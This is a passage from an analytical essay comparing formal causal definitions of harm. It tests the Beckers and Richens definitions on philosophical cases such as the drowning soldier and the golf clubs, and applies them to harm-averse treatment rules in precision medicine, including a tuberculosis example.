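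Richens and colleagues conclude that an act can cause a bad outcome without harming anyone. In their view, the officer only failed to benefit the soldier. Even that seems too strong, because a rescue attempt would not have benefited him. They acknowledge that path-specific harm can also equal 1 here if we exclude only the arrow from R to S₁, but they don't think this is what people want to know about the officer.

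Their model has a flaw that they do not mention. Under this model, neither definition implies that the second sniper harmed the soldier, although they take this harm as obvious and so require a default above 0. The last row of the table shows that the soldier would have drowned without the shot, and holding other variables fixed does not change this. We can repair the model by adding a variable for drowning, which happens only if nobody rescues the soldier and nobody shoots him first. If we hold that variable at its actual value of 0, the shot becomes a cause of his death. The verdict on the officer stays the same, so the objection still holds.

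Beckers and colleagues reply that such cases are a problem for theories of causation in general. In their simpler version, two soldiers wait for an officer to decide whether they should shoot a possible enemy. One is a spy, who will do the opposite of what the officer orders. If the officer orders them to shoot, the loyal soldier kills the victim. Otherwise, the spy does.

The modified Halpern–Pearl definition treats the officer's two choices alike. If he gives the order, we can hold fixed that the spy did not shoot, and then the victim would have lived without the order. If he does not give it, we can hold fixed that the loyal soldier did not shoot, and then the victim would have lived with the order. But people readily say that the order caused the death, and are much less willing to say that the officer caused it by not giving the order. Beckers and colleagues mention that one could appeal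 to norms to distinguish the two choices, but they don't pursue this because the difficulty is not specific to harm.

They are right about where the problem comes from, but the definition of harm still has the same problem. The appeal to norms also would not help with the drowning soldier. In the spy case, norms discourage giving the order, and people also regard giving the order as a cause. In the drowning case, norms favour a rescue, so a theory that is sensitive to norms would be more likely to count the officer's staying put as a cause.

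Changing the variables works better. If a single variable records which sniper shoots, we cannot hold fixed that the first sniper did not shoot without also holding fixed that the second one did, so the officer did not cause the death. This is the same remedy as using a single variable for the railway track, and it has the same weakness. Two snipers who each decide when to shoot would normally have a variable each, and a modeller would probably combine the variables only to avoid counting the officer as a cause, so the objection stands.

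Bellot and colleagues, who include Richens, later gave a formula for the causal account of harm and cited the BCH definition as an example of that account. Their formula takes the outcome of one decision as given and calculates what another decision would have led to. It has no default utility and holds nothing fixed, so under it the officer would do no harm, but neither would Batman's heart attack. It does not formalize the BCH definition or advance the dispute about holding variables fixed.

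### The golf clubs and the robber

Batman has no obligation to give Robin his golf clubs, and he decides to keep them. He does not know that Eve plans to rob Robin, or that she would not dare if Robin were holding a club. Eve robs Robin. Richens and colleagues use this case to show that the BCH definition can confuse harming with failing to benefit even when we hold nothing fixed.

Suppose that Robin's utility is 0.6 if he has the clubs, 0.5 if he has no clubs and nobody robs him, and 0.2 if Eve robs him. Batman keeps the clubs, and Eve robs Robin. We can leave the default utility at 0.5, the value at which Batman did no harm when there was no robber. Robin's utility is now below the default, and it would have been 0.6 if Batman had given him the clubs, so Batman did a harm of min(0.5, 0.6) − 0.2 = 0.3. Eve also did a harm of 0.3, since Robin would have had 0.5 if she had not robbed him.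 Under the RBT definition, Batman did no harm because his default action is to keep the clubs, while Eve did a harm of 0.3 because her default action is not to rob anyone.

If the default were lowered to 0.2, Batman would no longer count as harming Robin, but Eve would no longer count as causing harm either. Beckers and colleagues accept that Batman harmed Robin, but say he is not to blame. They argue that causing someone to have no golf clubs is very different from causing a robbery, and that their definition captures this difference because the default is the same in both stories and Robin falls below it only in the second. In their view, the rival definition gives the wrong answer. Batman has the same obligations in both stories, so Richens and colleagues "have no choice" but to conclude that he merely failed to benefit Robin.

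That last claim is too strong. Richens and colleagues can compare keeping the clubs with giving them away whether or not Batman had an obligation, which gives a harm of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The BCH figure of 0.3 is arguably better, because it covers what Robin lost in the robbery and leaves out the 0.1 he would have gained from owning golf clubs. The RBT definition has no cap, so it counts both.

The BCH verdict is consistent, but it does not help us find out who harmed Robin. If twenty other golfers walked past him that afternoon, and any of them could have lent him a club, then each of them harmed him by 0.3 too. Eve would be one of 22 people who harmed him equally. To single her out, we would need a separate theory of blame, and the answer would depend mostly on that theory.

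Klocksiem has proposed a distinction that might help, between harm occurring and an agent doing harm. Robin could then have suffered harm from the robbery even though Batman did him none. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg raise three sets of problems for this approach in *Doing Harm*. The BCH definition would have to be changed to adopt it anyway, because the definition attributes the harm to Batman's decision as well as to the robbery.

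Zhou's historical account would count Robin as worse off than before, so whether Batman harmed him depends on whether Batman's decision caused the robbery. Zhou relies on common-sense judgements about causation, without endorsing any theory of it. The common-sense judgement is probably that Eve caused the robbery and Batman did not, in which case Batman would not have harmed Robin. Beckers and colleagues cannot deny that Batman's decision was a cause, because under their definition every but-for cause is a cause.

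### The theft that someone else repays

In the repaid theft, Eve gives Bob the $K that Alice stole from him, so he ends up with his original $1. If the default is $1, Alice did not harm him under the BCH definition. Richens and colleagues use path-specific harm, taking stealing nothing as Alice's default action and excluding the arrow from the theft to Eve's gift. Without the theft but with the gift, Bob would have had 1 + K dollars, so the theft harmed him by K. They want to measure the harm this way because we may wish to punish Alice in proportion to what she did and reward Eve in proportion to what she gave.

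They reject a higher default because Bob has no reason to expect more than he started with. But they get their own figure by comparing Bob with a man who has 1 + K dollars because nobody robbed him and Eve still gave him money. This comparison doesn't require them to claim that Bob was entitled to that much, but it is no more natural than the default they reject.

They also suggest a compromise that keeps the default at $1 and uses a path-specific version of the BCH definition, but they are unsure how to formalize it. Excluding the path through Eve's gift only when we calculate the alternative is not enough. Bob would then have had 1 + K dollars, which the default caps at $1, and he actually has $1, so the harm is still 0. We would also have to remove the gift from what actually happened, leaving Bob with 1 − K dollars and making the harm K. This is the same as measuring his money just after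 the theft, which the BCH definition already allows. The default then stays at $1 however much Alice stole, and the harm rises with the amount.

Beckers and colleagues do not use this solution. Their reply also changes the story slightly by describing Bob as "none the wiser", whereas Richens and colleagues do not say that he never noticed. If he did notice, he may have had a bad week before Eve found out, and a full account of his utility would include that week.

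Neither group mentions that the theft also harmed Eve. If Alice had not stolen the money, Eve would still have her K dollars. With Eve's original wealth as her default, the BCH definition implies that Alice harmed her by K. The RBT definition gives the same figure if Alice's default action is to steal nothing. So even considering only the final balances, the total harm from the theft is K, and Alice can be punished in proportion. The objection would be more serious if the replacement money had cost nobody anything.

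A better objection concerns Eve's reward. Under the RBT definition, her gift benefited Bob by K compared with giving him nothing. Under the BCH formula for benefit, with a threshold of $1, the benefit is max(0, 1 − max(1, 1 − K)) = 0, because the gift only brought him back to the threshold. Barney's partial cure failed to count as a benefit for a similar reason. Choosing an earlier time for the outcome would still give a benefit of zero, since Bob never has more than $1.

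### The standard medicine and the rare reaction

Beckers and colleagues give their own counterexample to the RBT definition. A doctor prescribes a standard and very reliable medicine for a minor condition, and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the condition. They argue that the doctor clearly harmed the patient, but that the obvious default action is to prescribe the standard medicine. Since the doctor did that, the RBT definition implies that there was no harm.

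Suppose the patient's utility is 0.6 if the condition is untreated, 1 if the medicine works and 0.1 after the reaction. If the only alternative is no treatment and the default utility is 1, the BCH harm is min(1, 0.6) − 0.1 = 0.5. The RBT harm is 0 if the default action is to prescribe the medicine, and 0.5 if the default is no treatment.

Richens and colleagues would choose no treatment as the default here, as in the case where guidelines require treatment 2, because someone who asks whether a medicine harmed a patient wants to know what it did to her.

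Beckers and colleagues are not satisfied with this reply. They quote a remark by Richens and colleagues that people ask about harm in a context that implies a baseline, and they take it to mean that each situation has a single correct default. But the context in that remark is the context of the question. A relative who asks whether the medicine injured the patient is comparing the prescription with no treatment, while a hospital manager who asks whether the doctor departed from the guidelines is comparing it with the standard prescription. Both can ask about the same prescription, so the situation alone does not determine the default. The reply by Richens and colleagues therefore works, and the case does not show that the doctor caused no harm under their definition.

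It does show that Richens and colleagues have answered a different question from the one they started with. Their paper sets out to determine whether an agent's actions caused harm, and if so how much, a question that includes no baseline. Beckers and colleagues say this question remains unanswered, while Richens and colleagues regard it as incomplete without a baseline.

They also point out that the BCH definition has a similar gap, because no event can harm someone who ends up at or above the default utility. Suppose a patient has been ill for so long that 0.5 has become a reasonable default. Her health then improves to 0.8 for a few months, until a reaction to a new medicine brings her back to 0.5. Under the BCH definition, the medicine did not harm her, but the RBT harm compared with no treatment is 0.3. Beckers and colleagues could argue that her default rose during the good months,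 but then they would need to say how quickly a default adjusts.

### The lesser thief and the mercy shooting

Richens and colleagues describe two stories that have the same causal model. In the first, Bob has $2 and two thieves, Alice and Eve, are following him through a market. Alice notices that Eve, the better thief, is about to steal both dollars, and steals $1 first. Bob raises the alarm, so Eve can no longer rob him. In the second story, Eve has captured Bob and is about to torture him to death. Alice can see Bob but not Eve, and is too far away to stop her. She shoots Bob so that he dies without pain.

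In both stories, Alice acts only because Eve is there, and Eve acts only if Alice has not. Bob's utility is 2 if neither of them acts, 1 if Alice does, and 0 if Eve does.

| | Does Alice act? | Does Eve act? | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Yes | No | 1 |
| Alice does nothing | No | Yes | 0 |
| Alice does nothing, and we hold Eve's inaction fixed | No | No | 2 |

These are the equations for Bob's car, with Alice in place of the fence and Eve in place of the stationary car. With a default of 2, the BCH definition implies that Alice harmed Bob by 1 in both stories but did not strictly harm him in either.

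Richens and colleagues think that the thief harmed Bob and that the shooter, in the relevant sense, did not. For the thief, they exclude the arrow from Alice's theft to Eve's action. Bob would then have kept his $2, so the harm is 1. For the shooting, they include every path. Bob would have died under torture, so the harm is 0. They argue that we should not ignore the effect on Eve in the shooting because it is precisely why Alice fired. They conclude that "did Alice harm Bob?" has no single answer, and that definitions that apply one formula to every case are mistaken.

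The numbers give less reason for disagreement than either group suggests. In each story, the BCH definition gives an ordinary harm of 1 and a strict harm of 0, and the RBT definition gives a direct-path harm of 1 and a total harm of 0. Someone who wants to condemn the thief and clear the shooter can use ordinary harm for the thief and strict harm for the shooter. Richens and colleagues switch between direct and total harm in the same way, but neither definition includes a rule for when to switch.

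Richens and colleagues use Alice's motive to decide whether she harmed Bob, but her motive is not part of the model, and we can change it without changing what happens to him. Suppose the thief likes Bob and steals $1 because an alarm is the only way to save the rest of his money. By the reasoning Richens and colleagues apply to the shooting, she did not harm him, though he still loses the dollar. Now suppose the shooter has always hated Bob and wants to kill him before Eve can. The same reasoning implies that she harmed him, though he dies the same painless death.

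Richens and colleagues also mention psychological research in which people were more likely to see harm when someone caused an injury directly than when the injury was a side effect. This does not distinguish the two stories either, since Alice takes the money herself in one and fires the gun herself in the other.

Beckers and colleagues reply that Richens and colleagues are relying on intuitions about morality, and in this case the reply works. It is natural to say that the shooter and the thief both harmed Bob, but that only the shooter was justified. The manufacturer of Bob's car could likewise say that it harmed him but was justified. The thief also saved Bob from a worse loss, but she deserves no credit because that was not her aim.

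Beckers and colleagues could also avoid counting the shooting as harm by lowering the default to 1, the utility of a painless death. Torture would still count as harm, since it leaves Bob at 0. But with this default, the shooting would not count as harm even if Alice could have freed Bob instead. It is therefore better to leave the default at 2 and say that she was justified in the original case.

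### Whether harm is morally neutral

Beckers and colleagues argue that harm is morally neutral because natural events such as forest fires also cause harm. If "harm" had a moral meaning only when people cause it, we would need one analysis for fires and another for human actions. *Quantifying Harm* adds that harm and blame are closely connected, since people are usually to blame for an outcome only if it is a harm. It proposes future work to combine the two in a full theory of moral responsibility.

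Richens and colleagues can apply their definition to natural events by replacing the action with an event. Beckers and colleagues reply that the default for a natural event can be hard to identify. The obvious default for a forest fire is no fire, but it is harder to name one for the amount of rain that falls on a farm in a year. A default utility avoids this problem because it describes the victim's situation rather than the cause. The harvest a farmer can expect is the same whether a drought, a flood or a neighbour's goats ruin the crop.

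This gives Beckers and colleagues a better argument about the golf clubs than the one they use. Suppose that Batman would have given Robin the clubs, but a flood closed the road between them, and Eve robbed Robin as before. It seems reasonable to say that the flood harmed Robin, or at least that his losses were among the harm it did. If so, it is hard to explain why Batman's decision to keep the clubs, which had the same effect, did not harm Robin. The only difference is that Batman had a right to keep his clubs, and the idea of a right does not apply to a flood. A default action that implies the flood harmed Robin but Batman did not therefore depends on what Batman owed Robin.

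Richens and colleagues are inconsistent about this. They insist that the default action is only a baseline and not the morally preferable action. But they also say their solution to the original golf clubs case depends on the judgement that the owner has no ethical obligation to give the clubs away.

The BCH definition is not completely neutral either, since a waiter's default utility depends partly on custom and fairness. It requires a judgment about what the victim was entitled to, but not about what the person who caused the harm ought to have done, so it can also be applied to fires and floods. A snowstorm that keeps every diner at home harms an American waiter in the same way as a night of customers who leave no tips, because both leave him below the same default.

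Separating harm from blame also makes the definition harder to use in law. People who draft laws against causing harm usually want to limit what others do, not to make everyone who could have prevented a robbery liable. If the officer, Batman and twenty golfers have all done harm in the neutral sense, a law based on this definition would need a further test to excuse them, and Beckers and colleagues do not supply one.

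### How much freedom each definition leaves

Beckers and colleagues complain that choosing causal paths gives a modeller "a significant extra degree of freedom to tailor the results", on top of the freedom to choose a default action. Richens and colleagues make a similar complaint about the default utility. The two freedoms are not equal, and we can compare what each allows once we fix the variables, equations and utilities.

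Under either definition, a modeller can clear anyone of harm by choosing a suitable default. The modeller can set the default utility no higher than the victim's actual utility under the BCH definition, or name the action itself as the default under the RBT definition.

The definitions differ in how easily a modeller can find that someone caused harm. Under the BCH definition, harm requires an alternative that leads to a better outcome, with some variables held at their actual values if necessary. Excluding causal paths can produce all of these outcomes, because holding a variable fixed has the same effect as excluding all the arrows into it. But excluding only some of the arrows into a variable can produce outcomes that holding variables fixed cannot.

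Suppose a drug cures a patient's infection but gives her a rash. Her utility would be 0.4 without the drug. The cure adds 0.5 and the rash takes away 0.2, which leaves her at 0.7. The model has one variable each for the drug, the rash and the outcome.

| Change to the model | The patient's utility |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7 |
| Remove the drug | 0.4 |
| Remove the drug and hold the rash fixed | 0.2 |
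| Remove the drug but exclude its direct arrow to the outcome | 0.9 |

In the last row, the cure remains but the rash does not occur, so the drug's harm through the rash is 0.2. Under the BCH definition, the drug did no harm whatever the default, because neither outcome it allows is better than 0.7. Beckers and colleagues write that it is unclear whether choosing paths will always give the same results as their definition, and this example shows that it does not always do so.

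The difference disappears if we add a variable for the cure and hold it fixed. In general, if we put an extra variable in the middle of every arrow, holding one of these variables fixed has the same effect as excluding its arrow. A modeller who uses the BCH definition can therefore reach the same results by adding variables. But because the BCH definition uses the largest harm available, adding variables in this way can only increase the harm from an event or leave it unchanged. Under the RBT definition, the modeller picks one set of paths and ignores the others, which can increase or reduce the harm.

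The BCH definition also uses the same default utility for every event in a given situation, whereas under the RBT definition a modeller can choose a new default action for each question. In a lawsuit about the robbery, Eve's lawyer could not use a default utility of 0.2 for Eve and 0.5 for Batman, but could choose a separate default action for each under the RBT definition. The BCH definition therefore leaves the modeller less freedom. This is also why it gives awkward results for Batman and the officer, since any default that counts Eve or the sniper as harming the victim applies to everyone else in the story too.

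A definition that allows less freedom is not necessarily right, and some philosophers think that harm is relative to a comparison. Norcross holds that we can say an act is worse for someone than one alternative and better than another, but not that it harms them outright. Eggleston's *Some Acts Really Harm* criticizes this view and defends plain statements of the form "act A harms person X". If Norcross is right, Richens and colleagues were correct to require a baseline, and the absolute answer that the BCH definition is meant to give does not exist. But whether an act harms someone outright is a meaningful question if Eggleston is right, and the definition by Richens and colleagues leaves it out.

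Thieme's view in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit* is closer to that of Richens and colleagues. Thieme argues that the counterfactual comparative account fails in cases of preemption because it judges every act by the same criterion. On Thieme's account, situations raise questions about what is good for a person, and only some acts are directly relevant to each question. This would give a modeller a reason for choosing one comparison over another, a choice that Richens and colleagues leave to whoever is asking. The BCH definition also judges every act by the same criterion, and Thieme's diagnosis would explain why it has trouble with the officer case, if swimming out to certain failure is not a relevant alternative to staying on the bank.

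Less work addresses how to choose the paths. *Path-specific harm decomposition* treats harm along separate paths as a quantity to estimate within bounds, and cites statistical work on how treatments act through intermediate variables. Researchers could use such methods to measure the harm along a path once the path is chosen.

Immerman's account would remove the choice of default action, since it compares every action with doing nothing. It implies that the officer and Batman did no harm, and it counts the allergic reaction as harm. Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, argue that the account has fatal problems when an agent performs several actions at once. The account also implies that Alice did not harm Bob by stealing $1 from him, because Eve would have taken both dollars if Alice had done nothing.

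## Choosing treatments by harm: the dispute in precision medicine

Precision medicine tries to match treatments to individual patients. Statisticians and computer scientists disagree about whether a doctor choosing a treatment should consider only the patient's chance of recovery, or also give extra weight to the chance that the treatment kills someone who would have lived without it. The 2026 version of *Quantifying Harm* argues that this dispute is a simpler form of the one between the BCH and RBT definitions.

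### Two groups with the same trial results

Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, imagine a drug trial in which 10% of patients die in both the treated and untreated groups. The drug may affect no one's survival, or it may save 10% of patients and kill a different 10%. The trial results are the same in both cases, but a patient who wanted the drug for pain relief would like to know which is true.

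Their main example is a drug for a deadly disease. In a trial, 49% of patients survive with the drug and 21% without it, and the figures are the same for men and women. In a survey of patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug, 70% of each sex take it. Among men, 70% survive whether they take it or not. Among women, 27% of those who take it survive, compared with 70% of those who don't.

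If the trial and the survey describe the same population, we can combine them. 70% of men choose the drug and 70% of those men survive, so 49% of all men choose the drug and survive. The survival rate when every man gets the drug is also 49%, so the men who would avoid it must all die if given it. Similar reasoning gives the other figures.

| | Share of their sex | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
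|---|---|---|---|
| Men who would choose the drug | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Men who would avoid it | 30% | 0 | 70% |
| Women who would choose the drug | 70% | 27% | 0 |
| Women who would avoid it | 30% | 100% | 70% |

The drug therefore saves 49% of men and kills another 21%, who would have lived without it. It saves 28% of women and kills none who would otherwise have lived.

Write Pr(benefit) for the share of patients whom a treatment saves and Pr(harm) for the share who die with it but would have recovered without it. The average treatment effect is the recovery rate with treatment minus the rate without it. The earlier theorem that benefit minus harm equals the gain in expected utility then becomes:

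average treatment effect = Pr(benefit) − Pr(harm)

The average effect is 0.28 for both men (0.49 − 0.21) and women (0.28 − 0), so it does not show how the two groups differ.

Mueller and Pearl think that a woman should take the drug without hesitation and that a man has a real decision to make. They state no rule for that decision, but *Quantifying Harm* attributes to them the rule that a doctor should treat if and only if Pr(benefit) > (1 + λ)Pr(harm). This is the RBT rule with non-treatment as the default action and λ as the doctor's harm aversion. When λ is 0, the doctor treats whenever the average effect is positive, which is the standard rule. Under the attributed rule, the doctor stops treating men once λ reaches about 1.33.

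### The case for the standard rule

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, defend the standard rule and call the alternative "dangerously misguided". Their main objection is ethical. Given what a doctor knows about each patient, the standard rule leads to the most recoveries, so choosing treatments differently would mean more deaths. If λ is 2, the doctor would withhold the drug from men, and 21% of them would survive instead of 49%.

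Someone who gives extra weight to harm could accept this result, just as most people would let five patients die rather than kill Billy for his organs. But Billy knows he would be the one to die, whereas nobody knows which men the drug would kill. As far as anyone can tell, every man has a better chance with the drug, so it is hard to justify withholding it for the patients' own sake.

Koch and colleagues discuss a similar objection from Gelman and Mikhaeil, who imagine a game of Russian roulette in which a player must choose between a one in six and a one in seven chance of death. The riskier option scores higher if the two outcomes are independent and being saved by the safer option counts half as much as being saved by the riskier one.

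Koch and colleagues reply that giving harm extra weight could make sense, with the same numbers, for a judge deciding whether to release a defendant or set cash bail. In their example, bail prevents the rearrest of 14% of defendants but causes the rearrest of another 12%. A judge may reasonably give more weight to the 12%, because the state imposed bail on them. This is a fair defence of weighting harm in some decisions, but a patient who wants to survive, like the roulette player, bears the whole risk and gains nothing from the extra weight.

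A simpler way to help the men is to ask them whether they would choose the drug. The average effect is positive for those who would and negative for those who would not, so the standard rule then treats only the first group, and 70% of all men survive. Dawid and Senn argue more generally that learning more about the patient improves the standard rule too.

They doubt that doctors will often have figures like these, because a trial and a survey rarely cover the same people. Even in TARGET, an arthritis trial with two nearly identical sub-studies by protocol, the two groups of patients differed at the start, and the results differed for a drug tested in both.

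### Harm as a lower chance of recovery

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, distinguish two kinds of harm. A treatment does counterfactual harm to a patient who fares worse with it than they would have without it. It does interventionist harm if it lowers the patient's expected utility, given what the doctor knows about them.

They argue that "do no harm" in medicine cannot simply mean avoiding counterfactual harm. Suppose trials find a new treatment no worse than the old one. A doctor who prescribes the new treatment has met the standard of due care, even if it kills some patients whom the old one would have saved.

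This shows that the doctor was not negligent, but those patients may still have been harmed. Beckers and colleagues would say that the doctor harmed them without being to blame. Interventionist harm is also better suited to judging decisions than to describing what happens to a particular patient. In the earlier example of two treatments, a woman who dies of an allergic reaction to treatment 2 suffers no interventionist harm, because the treatment had raised her chance of survival from 50% to 80%.

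Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) reply to Mueller and Pearl in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, arguing that the two ways of detecting harm "will always concur". Watson and Beckers (2026) use the result behind this claim in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*. The result is that trial and survey data together prove that Pr(harm) is above 0 if the average effect is negative among patients who would choose the treatment or among those who would avoid it, and not otherwise. In the example, the average effect is negative among the men who would avoid the drug. But two doctors who agree that the drug harms some men can still disagree about whether to give it to a man whose choice they don't know, because the standard rule recommends the drug and the rule with λ at 2 does not.

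### Where the BCH definition stands

*Quantifying Harm* argues that both sides' approaches have limits it had already identified. Like Richens and colleagues, Mueller and Pearl use but-for causation and make the absence of treatment the default. Dawid and Senn, and Sarvet and Stensrud, maximise expected utility, which ignores whether an outcome is above or below a default. The paper adds that the debate concerns harm to a single patient, whereas health policy usually affects groups.

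The criticism of Mueller and Pearl is correct if they intend the rule attributed to them. The criticism of the standard rule matters less here, because most of this debate considers only two outcomes, recovery and death. If the default is recovery, no outcome is better than the default, so by the earlier result about capped utility, the option with the least expected BCH harm is the one with the highest recovery rate, as long as we count only but-for causes. For the men, the expected harm is 0.21 if they are given the drug and 0.49 if it is withheld. The BCH definition is counterfactual, like Mueller and Pearl's approach, but minimizing expected BCH harm leads to the same treatment that Dawid and Senn recommend.

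Preemption can reverse this. Thirty percent of the men would die whether or not they took the drug. Suppose the drug kills every man who dies after taking it, before the disease can, and does not cure the disease in those men. If the model has a variable for death from the disease, we can hold it fixed, and the drug then harms all 51% of men who die after taking it. Withholding the drug still harms 49%. A doctor who minimised expected harm would withhold it, and survival would fall from 49% to 21%. Strict harm gives the same figures, because the extra 30% would have been no worse off without the drug. The full BCH definition is therefore open to Dawid and Senn's ethical objection.

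### What a randomised trial can identify

A trial shows how many patients recover under each option, but no patient can take both. If the drug would save one patient and kill another, one of the two would recover if both took it, and one would recover if neither did. The same is true of a pair in which one patient recovers either way and the other dies either way. We could replace any number of pairs of one kind with pairs of the other without changing the trial results.

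A rule can therefore rank two options from trial data alone only if treating both patients has the same total value in either kind of pair. Sarvet and Stensrud give this condition, which other researchers call "gain equality". The table shows the gain from treating each type of patient under each rule.

| Type of patient | Standard rule | Harm aversion λ | BCH, but-for causes only | BCH, if the drug kills those who would die anyway |
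|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug saves them | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The drug kills them, and they would have recovered | −1 | −(1 + λ) | −1 | −1 |
| They recover either way | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| They die either way | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

For the standard rule and the but-for version of BCH harm, the first two rows add up to 0, as do the last two, so a trial is enough. For the RBT rule, the first two rows add up to −λ, so a trial is not enough in general when λ is above 0. The last column also fails the condition. Records of causes of death could show how many patients the drug kills, but the harm of withholding it is Pr(benefit), which the trial does not determine.

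A trial does limit these probabilities. In the example, only 21% of patients survive without the drug, so Pr(harm) cannot exceed 21%. Pr(benefit) must be between 28% and 49%. Dawid and Senn point out that trial data determine the exact values only if the outcome of at least one option is certain, which is very unusual.

Watson and Beckers reply that a doctor can often apply the rule without exact values. Since Pr(benefit) is the average effect plus Pr(harm), the rule says to treat if Pr(harm) is below the average effect divided by λ. In an example that Dawid and Senn use to show that the probabilities remain uncertain, the average effect is 0.28, so with λ at 2 the threshold is 0.14. The trial alone allows a Pr(harm) of up to 0.21, so it can't show whether Pr(harm) is below the threshold. Survey data lower the limit to 0.12, which is enough to recommend treatment.

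In another example, the survey data lower the limit only to 0.16. Watson and Beckers then assume that the treatment does not reduce the chance of recovery for any kind of patient. This assumption lowers the limit to 0.115, and the rule again recommends treatment.

Such a treatment can do harm in Watson and Beckers's model because they allow a patient's recovery to be partly a matter of chance, even given all its causes. Suppose a useless pill leaves every patient with the same 50% chance of recovery as before. In their model, each patient has a 25% chance of being someone who dies with the pill and would have recovered without it. The pill therefore harms a quarter of patients and benefits another quarter. Watson and Beckers suggest that λ should be lower in such models. That may correct the decisions, but it is still odd to say that a useless pill harms anyone. The BCH definition avoids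 this by assuming that the context determines what would have happened to each patient, which Dawid and Senn find hard to accept.

### Three treatments for tuberculosis

A different objection is based on the circular ranking of tuberculosis treatments mentioned earlier. Sawant and Stensrud describe an imaginary patient with latent tuberculosis, which causes no illness yet but can become active and kill. They rank six outcomes and use the ranks as utilities.

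| Outcome | Utility | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | 1 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics | 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5/6 |
| Latent tuberculosis | 4 | 5/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cure with side effects | 5 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Cure without side effects | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |

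Each option has an expected utility of 3.5. Sawant and Stensrud then compare the options in pairs by how many patients would be better or worse off after switching from one to the other.

| Change | Better off | Worse off |
|---|---|---|
| From no treatment to strong antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| From strong to weak antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| From no treatment to weak antibiotics | 1/6 to 1/3 | 2/3 to 5/6 |

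The figures are ranges because trial data don't determine them exactly. Strong antibiotics make half of all patients better off by curing them. They also help patients who would have died untreated but get resistant tuberculosis instead. This group could be anywhere from none to one sixth of all patients.

Suppose a hospital changes treatment whenever at least as many patients would be better off as worse off. It would change from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment.

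Better data would not necessarily remove the cycle. Sawant and Stensrud describe a population in which each change in the cycle makes exactly two thirds of patients better off. Their printed figures mistakenly imply that weak antibiotics cure half of all patients instead of one sixth. Changing one outcome in the third group from a cure to resistant tuberculosis corrects the error, and the cycle remains.

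| Share of patients | Utility with no treatment | Utility with strong antibiotics | Utility with weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1/6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Sawant and Stensrud recommend choosing by expected utility, which cannot produce a cycle. They note that the ranking then depends on the utilities. If the six outcomes have utilities of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics are best, but if the utilities are 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, giving no treatment is best.

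### Does the cycle affect either definition?

The cycle arises because the baseline changes with each comparison and every loss, whether death or a side effect, counts equally. Richens and colleagues measure the size of each loss and compare all the options with one default action. The table gives the expected RBT harm of each option, assuming that a patient's outcomes under the three options are independent.

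| Default action | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Strong antibiotics | 0.83 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Weak antibiotics | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0 |

With a fixed default action, each option has a single score, so the ranking cannot be circular. If a hospital instead makes each new treatment its next default, the RBT rule lets it change treatment only when the new one's expected utility, minus λ times its harm, is higher than the current one's expected utility. Every change therefore raises expected utility, so the hospital can never return to a treatment it has left. Here, all three options have the same expected utility, so it never changes treatment. Three hospitals with different defaults would each keep their own treatment, which is consistent but gives little help to a patient choosing between them.

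BCH harm also gives each option a single score. Suppose the default is latent tuberculosis, with a utility of 4, since that is the patient's condition at diagnosis. If we count any utility above 4 as 4, the average utility is 3.5 for no treatment, 3 for strong antibiotics and 3.17 for weak ones. If the outcomes are independent, the best available capped utility is 3 for the 5/72 of patients who would die untreated and get resistant tuberculosis from either antibiotic, and 4 for everyone else, so it averages 4 − 5/72 = 3.93. Counting only but-for causes, an option's expected harm is 3.93 minus its own average, which gives 0.43 for no treatment, 0.93 for strong antibiotics and 0.76 for weak ones.

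In the population with four groups, the average best outcome is 3.83, and the three amounts of harm fall to 0.33, 0.83 and 0.67. We cannot tell from the trials which amounts are right, but the treatments rank the same either way.

Koch and colleagues attribute the cycle to the use of three separate two-way choices. If we count only but-for causes, the earlier result about capped utility implies that BCH harm cannot produce a cycle even across separate choices. If we also count causes that appear only when other variables are held fixed, each option still has one score as long as the list of options stays the same, but the result no longer rules out a cycle among two-way choices.

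The choice of default is a more serious problem for the BCH definition in this example. The next table gives the average capped utility for four defaults. In each row, the option with the highest figure is the least harmful.

| Default utility | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (cure without side effects) | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 5 (cure with side effects) | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.33 |
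| 4 (latent tuberculosis) | 3.50 | 3.00 | 3.17 |
| 3 (tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics) | 2.67 | 2.50 | 3.00 |

With a default of 4, a doctor who minimised expected harm would leave the patient untreated, with a one in six chance of dying within a year. The doctor would instead prescribe weak antibiotics with a default of 3, since they harm nobody under that default.
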